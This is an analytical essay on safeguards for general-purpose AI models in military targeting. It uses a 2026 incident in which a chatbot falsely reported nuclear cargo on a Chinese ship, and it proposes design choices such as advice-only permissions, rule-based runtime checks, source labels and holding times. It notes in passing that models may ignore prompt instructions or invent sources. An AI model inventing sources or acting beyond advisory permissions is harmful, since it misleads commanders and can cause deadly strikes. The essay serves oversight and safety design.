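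A hospital that adopts a bad tool risks a lawsuit, and when a chatbot invents a legal citation, a judge notices. Such consequences slow civilian users down and show them their errors. Military commanders are instead pushed to adopt tools quickly, because they fear the enemy will do so first. The Pentagon's strategy also directs officials to review funding for exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities." Taxpayers pay for failed projects. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, so the failure of any one would do little damage. Classification and legal doctrines such as the state secrets privilege keep outsiders from finding out how the tools perform.

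Sullivan also cites military researchers who attributed about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, often because people saw what they expected to see. This problem long predates language models, and it means that staff checking a model's work may share its mistake and then record the strike as a success.

He overstates the contrast a little. Some faulty civilian tools go unnoticed for years, and a military does face consequences for errors that hurt its own people. The Patriot shootdowns led to inquiries in Britain and the United States. Ukraine's Brave1 program lets foreign companies test weapons at the front, where they get technical feedback almost at once. Sullivan objects to Brave1 because Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk.

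Combined with the carrier studies, his argument suggests that militaries learn fastest from errors whose victims are close by. If sailors set an arresting engine wrongly, the pilot may die in front of the whole deck. If planners strike an empty warehouse in another country because of a wrong label, they may never learn of the mistake. The Minab strike became known because it killed more than 150 people at a school. Roberts proposed in 1990 that an organization counts as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Enterprise's crew could apply this test by counting landings, but a command that does not know which of its strikes were wrong cannot apply it to its targeting.

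High reliability also would not answer one of Sullivan's objections. He writes that AI tools let Israeli forces in Gaza go from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day. The law of war requires militaries to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage for each strike separately. An organization that made almost no errors in the carrier sense could therefore still cause far more civilian deaths with hundreds of times as many targets, even if every target were lawful and correctly identified.

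### Current rules for checking AI output

Almost all public evidence about current practice comes from unnamed people who spoke to Lillis and Cohen for CNN, and other outlets have relayed their report. No published official document confirms it. Classified rules may exist, and individual commands may check their tools carefully.

Those sources said that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards, with no common standard for verifying the output, according to Hindustan Times. One person familiar with current policy said the use of AI in targeting was growing, but there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire, Outlook India reports. The strategy that set the 30-day target also calls for giving three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models, at every level of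 classification. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes the decentralized approach as both an opportunity for innovation and a source of errors.

Carriers were decentralized too. Captains ran their ships differently, and the researchers doubted that it would be wise to make them all alike. But sailors who moved between carriers found the same ranks, specialized vocabulary and basic manuals, so captains' practices varied within shared rules based on what had gone wrong before. If CNN's sources are right, military users of AI also work in different ways but lack such shared rules. An analyst who moves from one command to another may find a different chatbot and different ideas about how much to check.

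Nobody has published a comparison by age that shows younger analysts trust AI too readily. Several of these sources give that impression, but older colleagues often think such things about younger ones. Youth alone is unlikely to cause trouble, because the carriers relied on 20-year-olds, but those sailors worked beside chiefs who had spent much of their careers with the same kind of equipment. A senior intelligence analyst may know a great deal about ships' cargo and how sources mislead, but she has had only a few years with chatbots, and the one she uses may be months old. She can teach a junior colleague to go back to the original manifest, but neither of them has 20 years' experience of how the model goes wrong.

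## Design choices that loosen the coupling

An analyst's careful habits help only if she has something to notice and time to act on it, and both depend partly on how engineers build the decision chain. Dulac and colleagues rank backups and protective devices among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer. They prefer to remove a hazard or make it much less likely, often by simple means. For example, plugs that fit only one socket prevent wiring errors without alarms or training.

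Engineers and commanders could make nine design choices to loosen the coupling in a chain that includes a general-purpose model. Some remove connections, and others add a check or a delay.

### Fewer paths into and out of the model

The simplest choice is to let the model only advise. Its account can read certain records and write in a draft folder, but has no permission to send messages, redirect a drone or pass coordinates to a launcher. The surrounding software has to enforce these limits, because the model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. A wrong answer then stays in the folder until a person passes it on, which loosens the coupling. The model also interacts with fewer systems, which reduces complexity.

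GenAI.mil had restrictions of this kind in September, when users could not connect it to an inbox. As one official's complaint showed, such restrictions mean that staff have to move results by hand and cannot use agents that do a whole task. The Patriot battery that killed a Navy pilot in 2003 shows the danger of the opposite arrangement, since making its launchers ready was enough to fire them.

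Advice can still do harm, and Williams and Yampolskiy count informing people as one of the ways an AI system controls things. They suggest listing everything the system's output can affect, from text on a screen to a physical result, and estimating the worst harm at each point. For the false report about the Chinese ship, the list would run from a chat window to a standard intelligence report to an armed boarding party. The possible harm grew at each point, although the chatbot's permissions never changed.

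Commanders can also keep some systems unconnected. According to Dulac and colleagues, air traffic controllers do this by dividing the sky into sectors and each flight into phases, and by limiting and controlling handovers between sectors. They also keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters. A headquarters could similarly use one model for logistics and airspace and another for intelligence and targeting, with no shared memory. If twelve systems run on one model, there are 66 possible pairs of systems that share a model. Splitting the systems evenly between two models reduces this to 30 pairs, and splitting them among three reduces it to 18.

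Separation may mean that nobody connects facts that belong together, as happened with the two databases at Minab. One remedy is to share original records between the separated parts but not the conclusions drawn from them. Air traffic control is good evidence that separation works, although pilots cooperate with controllers and an enemy would not.

### Forms, rules and source labels

The model can fill in a form instead of writing a paragraph. It picks the type of object from a list, then enters a grid reference, the date of the newest photograph and the ID number of each record it used. A short conventional program then checks the form against fixed rules, and might reject it if the photograph is more than 90 days old, the location is on a list of protected sites, or a cited record does not exist. This mainly reduces complexity, because fewer kinds of output can reach the next system.

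In a related arrangement called runtime assurance, a simple program monitors a complicated one as it runs and intervenes when the complicated one leaves safe limits. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of an AI-controlled helicopter that switches to hovering if it flies too low or too fast. In a decision chain, the safe fallback is usually to send the file to a person.

Simple software suits the check because people can test it properly. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes programs with human-written rules as "just software," for which standard test methods work. It says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many components that use machine learning. But human-written rules cover only what their writers thought of. Horowitz and colleagues point out that rule-based systems often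 make operations more reliable in predictable settings but perform poorly in new ones. For example, if the model labeled a water tanker as a launcher and supplied a recent photograph and a valid grid reference, the target would pass every rule above.

If the imagery was seven years old, a rule about dates would probably have flagged the school in Minab, along with every other building on the list with old photographs. Staff would then have had to order new images or waive the rule, and with a deadline for the first day they might well have waived it. A rejection should at least include the reason, because "photograph dated 2019" is more useful to a planner than "rejected." Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment with a simulated household robot in which inexperienced users corrected the robot's failures more accurately when it explained the cause. Its explanations were right about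 90 percent of the time.

Source labels address a different problem: a reader often cannot tell where a sentence came from. Each statement's label would show whether the model copied it from a record or inferred it, and would give the record's number and the model's version. The labels would have to stay attached when someone pastes the text into another document. The software that fetched the records should add the labels, since a model can invent a source when a user asks for one. Labels reduce complexity by making information more direct, but they do little to loosen coupling, because a reader can act on a labeled report as quickly as on an unlabeled one.

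NORAD made a comparable change when it redesigned its filler message, but a label for AI-written text is harder to design. If most reports soon include some machine-written text, readers will learn almost nothing from a general label such as "AI-assisted," while a specific one, such as "inferred from one intercept and one web page," would still be informative.

Some readers may also trust a statement more because it came from an AI. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes how a group that is overconfident in AI can settle on the AI's output, and how an analyst might hesitate to challenge a system that colleagues think is all-knowing. It also describes the opposite effect, in which AI widens the range of options a group considers, which takes longer but may lead to a better decision. The content of the label therefore matters. Regan notes in his article for the Lieber Institute that an engineer,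 a commander and an operator need different explanations of the same system. The engineer may need the model's version, while the commander needs to know that nobody has looked at the original document.

### Another source, and time to consult it

A second checker is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the model. To achieve this, designers can give the checker another sensor or the original document, and hide the model's answer until the checker has recorded its own. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) describes how the DC-10 airliner had backup hydraulic lines, but all three ran through the same part of the fuselage, and one accident destroyed them together. Two models that read the same outdated database entry are vulnerable in the same way.

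Separate evidence loosens the coupling because it gives staff another way to reach an answer. The best support for this comes from NORAD's satellites and radars. Collecting separate evidence takes sensor time, which is scarce in a war, and some targets have no second source.

A holding time is a period during which software keeps an approved target before anyone can act on it. Unlike a limit on targets per hour, it delays strikes without capping how many the command can carry out each hour. Suppose a command approves 40 targets an hour and holds each for two hours. After the first two hours, 80 targets are waiting at any moment and 40 are released every hour. If planners start two hours earlier, the command carries out as many strikes as it would without the holding time.

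A limit on how many targets the software releases each hour reduces the number of strikes if it is lower than the number the command wants. The limit can be based on how many reviewers are on duty. Ten reviewers who need half an hour for each target can check 20 an hour, so the software would release 20, and with ten more reviewers it would release 40. A commander who wanted more strikes would then have to find more reviewers, because shortening the check would not raise the limit.

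Both devices loosen the coupling directly and leave the complexity as it was. Their value depends on what people do with the time. Williams and Yampolskiy name four things that decide whether people can step in before an accident:

- the delay between the AI system's output and its effect
- how much of the system's state people can see
- how closely they watch it
- whether they can correct a fault once they find it

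A two-hour hold does not prevent a mistaken strike if nobody opens the file during that time. A hold therefore works best when it comes with a task, such as checking the file against separate data.

The evidence for holding times in targeting is indirect. Dulac and colleagues attribute part of the safety of carrier flight decks, at least in peacetime, to the crew's many ways of delaying or diverting aircraft. Automated stock trading has almost no delay, and Williams and Yampolskiy cite it as a system that can fail catastrophically before its operators notice anything wrong.

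Commanders can also take reversible steps before irreversible ones. If a ship looks suspicious, they could ask for its manifest, follow it, call it by radio and fly a drone over it before sending a boarding party. Each step takes time and may bring new information.

A reversible step is informative only if a threat and a harmless contact would respond to it differently. Captain Rogers's test of Flight 655 with a missile-guidance radar was poor because an airliner could not detect the radar and a determined attacker might have ignored it.

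Cautious steps can also alarm other governments or warn a target, which may escape. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state does something it never intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts deliberately but crosses a line it did not know about. American officers might see following a Chinese ship with armed aircraft as a step they can undo, while Beijing might see it as a threat.

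### Fixed versions and days without the model

Keeping one version of a model in use reduces complexity because people can learn how it behaves, but they go without newer and often better models. Rollback lessens this drawback because staff can try a new version while keeping the old one installed, and switch back if the new one does worse.

Rolling back to the previous model version does not remove what the new version has already written into a shared database. Staff need the version number on each entry to find the ones the new version wrote, so rollback works much better if the command also uses source labels.

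Official approvals make it harder to roll back to an earlier version of a model. Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that security authorization for a service's network routinely takes three to six months or longer, while the Pentagon's strategy allows 30 days from a model's release to its use. The Army needs a separate assessment before a tool approved for its main network can run on devices in the field. Each service also sets its own standard of evidence, so the Navy's testers don't even have to read the Air Force's case for a model. Courtney proposes a shared, tiered certification and a standard list of each model's components. He wants to speed up adoption, but a shared certificate would also make it easier to keep an older version approved as a fallback.

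These approvals mostly concern security. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026) tells staff that all the portal's models have passed rigorous security evaluations. That is reassuring about leaks and intrusions, but a secure model can still misidentify a water tanker as a launcher.

The last of the nine choices is to practice working without the model. A headquarters could switch it off for one day a month and do the same work with maps, telephones and the original reports. This loosens the coupling by keeping a substitute available. Williams and Yampolskiy rate a fault as easy to correct when operators can turn an AI system off without disruption, and hard to correct when the work cannot continue without it. They also note that people lose skill as automation increases, so the driver of an autonomous car that fails has to take over when she is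 out of practice.

Soldiers at Fort Irwin still had whiteboard maps when the network failed, which is a small piece of evidence that keeping a manual fallback works, but it can take a lot of staff time. Writing the transport command's daily summary by hand once a month would take about half a working day, but doing so every day for a week requires staff whom the command may since have moved to other jobs. A day without the model might also look like one of the exercises without AI whose funding the Pentagon's strategy wants officials to review.

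### The Chinese ship report with these choices in place

The false report of spring 2026 began when an analyst asked a chatbot a question, and it ended with aircraft in the air. Some of the nine design choices would have made a large difference in that incident, and others would have made none.

| Choice | Likely effect on the false report |
|---|---|
| Advice-only access | None, since people carried the report forward |
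| Unconnected systems | Might have stopped it by keeping the chatbot away from signals intelligence |
| Form and fixed rules | Might have stopped it, if the form required a line of the manifest for each claim about cargo |
| Source labels | Would probably have slowed it, since officers would have seen a chatbot's inference |
| Second check on separate data | Would probably have stopped it |
| Holding time | Would have slowed it and allowed a check |
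| Reversible steps first | Would have slowed it, by putting a request for the manifest before the boarding party |
| Fixed version | Little |
| Practice without the model | Little, though it might have kept the analyst used to reading manifests |

A safeguard would probably have been most useful at the second use of AI, which turned the chatbot's answer into a standard report. The report drew on intelligence gathered in Hawaii and went to forces in the Middle East, and each transfer took the text further from people who might have known what the manifest contained. If a label had stayed with the text, the officers at the end would have known whom to call.

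The second check would have taken little effort, because the command in Hawaii already had the intelligence about the manifest. But it would not have resolved every possible version of the case. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, according to The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo*. If the manifest listed a machine part with both civilian and nuclear uses, an officer who compared the documents might still have been unsure. If the intelligence from Hawaii was wrong, comparing the documents would have confirmed the error.

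None of the nine choices would have helped if the analyst had used a commercial chatbot on another computer and typed the result into a blank report, because forms, labels and limits work only inside the official system. They also have little effect on a reader who wants to believe the report. Hindustan Times notes that the United States had vowed to keep nuclear weapons from Iran, so officers might have expected to find something like a cargo of nuclear components. The crew of the Vincennes had also formed expectations before the evidence arrived.

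### Safeguards that backfire

Perrow objected that safeguards add parts and so create new ways to fail. Scott Sagan developed the point in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which discusses the pressure to hire more guards for American nuclear facilities after the September 11 attacks. He argued that extra guards could increase the danger they were meant to reduce.

Norman summarizes Sagan's three reasons why adding safeguards may not make a system safer. Supposedly separate safeguards often share a weakness, as the DC-10's hydraulic lines did. People also check less thoroughly when they know that others are checking, which Sagan calls shirking and psychologists call bystander apathy. Norman suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft in 2004, since more than 100 people had reviewed it without noticing that some switches were apparently upside down.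 Finally, people who feel safer take more risks, as drivers do when they wear seat belts.

Extra checks could fail in three ways in a targeting staff. Two reviewers who read the same brief share its mistakes. A fourth reviewer may skim a file that three colleagues have approved. Planners who know that Maven now searches for reasons to reject a target may check the target less carefully.

Nobody has the data to say how much extra guards reduce one another's effectiveness. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004), a reply to Sagan, shows that the result of adding guards depends strongly on the assumptions. In one of Sagan's models, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each extra guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95.

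The same arithmetic applies to people who review targets. If each of *n* reviewers notices a given error with probability *p*, and they miss errors independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Reviewers | Each loses 15 points per added colleague | Each keeps 85% per added colleague | Each keeps 95% per added colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
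| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

On Sagan's assumption, two reviewers are best and six are useless. On the mildest assumption, six do better than four, though the gain after the third is small. In every column of the table, a second reviewer is worth having, but a sixth does not add much. Real reviewers would do worse than the table's figures if they read the same documents, because their mistakes would not be independent.

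Bunn also noted that extra people can do things that one person cannot, such as enforcing a rule that two people must be present whenever one acting alone could cause a catastrophe. He wanted to settle the question with exercises in which mock attackers test guard forces of different sizes and a team independent of the guards designs the test. A command could run a similar test by planting errors in old target files and varying the number of reviewers. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's reasoning with a computer simulation of a simple security system, which supported two of the three mechanisms, including shared weaknesses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but measuring its strength requires tests with real people.

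Sagan's argument applies mainly to those of the nine choices that add parts. A second checker, a rule-based program, a labeling system and a holding queue can each fail, or people can trust them too much. Restricting the model's permissions, separating systems and keeping the model at one version mostly remove possible interactions. Dulac and colleagues draw the same distinction when they object that Perrow considered only redundancy. A designer who accepts both arguments would first remove connections, then add a few checks that have little in common.

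### Waivers and deadlines

Any delay that a command can waive is likely to shrink. Norman calls this the dedicated worker problem, in which people who care about finishing the job prop locked doors open with wastebaskets and write long passwords on notes beside the screen. Planners who face a two-hour hold may approve targets early so that the hold expires before anyone has read the file, or classify ordinary buildings as urgent.

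Such exceptions can become routine, as they did at NASA. According to Dulac and colleagues, the Space Shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers at any time, in a program with just over 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, some of which had a backup. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a related process called practical drift, in which local habits slowly depart from written procedure because the shortcuts save time. Nothing goes wrong for a long while, until an unusual event requires everyone to work closely together and they find that they no longer follow the same procedure. A first day with 1,000 strikes would be that kind of event for a targeting staff.

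A command can make a holding time harder to waive without forbidding waivers. If software enforces the hold, someone has to act to skip it, and the system can record who did so, when and why. An inspector who finds 900 exceptions for 1,000 targets can then see that operators routinely skip the hold. A holding time enacted by Congress would also be harder to remove than one in a policy memo, because the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

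The objection that an enemy may act faster is strongest for missile defense, where a crew has seconds or a few minutes to respond and a holding time could lead to the loss of the ship. A general-purpose model is also a poor choice for deciding whether to fire, because its answers can vary. Purpose-built software with rules the crew has tested beforehand, as on Aegis ships, is better suited to that decision. The crew could still use a general-purpose model for tasks such as looking for gaps in a draft rule the day before, when there is time to check its suggestions.

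If the target is a mobile launcher that may drive away in ten minutes, a two-hour hold is too long, but a form, a source label and a check with a second sensor may take only a minute or two. Almost any of the nine choices would work for a building that has stood in one place for years or a cargo ship that needs days to reach port.

A command needs different rules for different deadlines, and someone outside the targeting team should decide which rule applies, because planners in a hurry will tend to classify everything as urgent. The temptation may be greatest where mistakes are most serious. Horowitz and colleagues argue that nuclear states are more likely to accept risky automation when they doubt their weapons would survive a first strike, which is when a false alarm would be most dangerous.

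### Official guidance

American test guidance supports several of these choices. According to the Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook, comprehensive testing no longer works for many AI components because their outputs are unpredictable, small changes in input can have large effects, people cannot easily see how they work, and the systems change quickly. The CSIAC (2025) slides on the guidebook, from a Pentagon-sponsored information center, add that the effects of corrupted training data are hard to find. The guidebook recommends involving testers early and using formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for checking whether a program meets a requirement. These methods are much easier to apply to a small rule-based checker than to a model with billions of weights.

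The guidebook leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI, which includes chatbots, to later editions. Staff who wanted to test a language model for targeting had to adapt advice the department wrote largely for systems with narrower tasks.

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers runtime assurance, continuous testing, testing by simulated opponents and certification for particular tasks. Task-specific certification fits general-purpose models well, because a model certified to summarize cables would not be permitted to identify launchers on that basis. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the Air Force, had already endorsed continuous testing that includes monitoring a system in use.

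Holding times and limits on targets are decisions about how a command uses a system, so they belong in what the military calls a concept of employment. Under the February guidebook, testers should help shape that concept. They could test a hold by measuring how many planted errors staff catch with no hold, a 30-minute hold and a two-hour hold.

According to Courtney, section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 told the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to write common standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models. Standards written under that law would be harder to set aside than the advice in a guidebook.

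British and NATO documents are more general. The United Kingdom's Joint Service Publication 936, issued in 2024, sets out who is responsible for making military AI dependable. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, include the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This implies that a unit can work without the system, but the unit still has to arrange practice in doing so.

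### A hazard analysis of the boarding order

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, Leveson's method for finding safeguards, analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and work backwards. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives, then check each command for four ways it could be unsafe: nobody gives it when it is needed, somebody gives it when it is dangerous, it comes too early or too late, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. The February guidebook includes a scheme for analyzing AI hazards, which it applies to failures of self-driving cars.

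Applied to the order to board the Chinese ship, the four questions give these results:

- **Not given when needed.** The ship really carries weapons components, and officers wait so long for confirmation that it reaches port.
- **Given when dangerous.** The cargo is harmless, and American forces board a Chinese ship.
- **Given too early.** Officers issue the order before anyone has compared the report with the manifest.
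- **Continued too long.** Someone discovers the mistake, but the boarding team does not hear of it in time.

Analysts then ask what could cause each of these and write a requirement to prevent it. The first leads to a limit on how long any hold can last, which depends on the ship's speed. If the ship is three days from port and a boarding takes half a day to prepare, officers have up to two and a half days to check the manifest. The second and third lead to source labels and a check against the original document. The fourth leads to a requirement that few of the nine choices cover, which is to have a reliable way to recall a team that is already moving. The officers in the real episode evidently had one, since the operation stopped with aircraft in the air.
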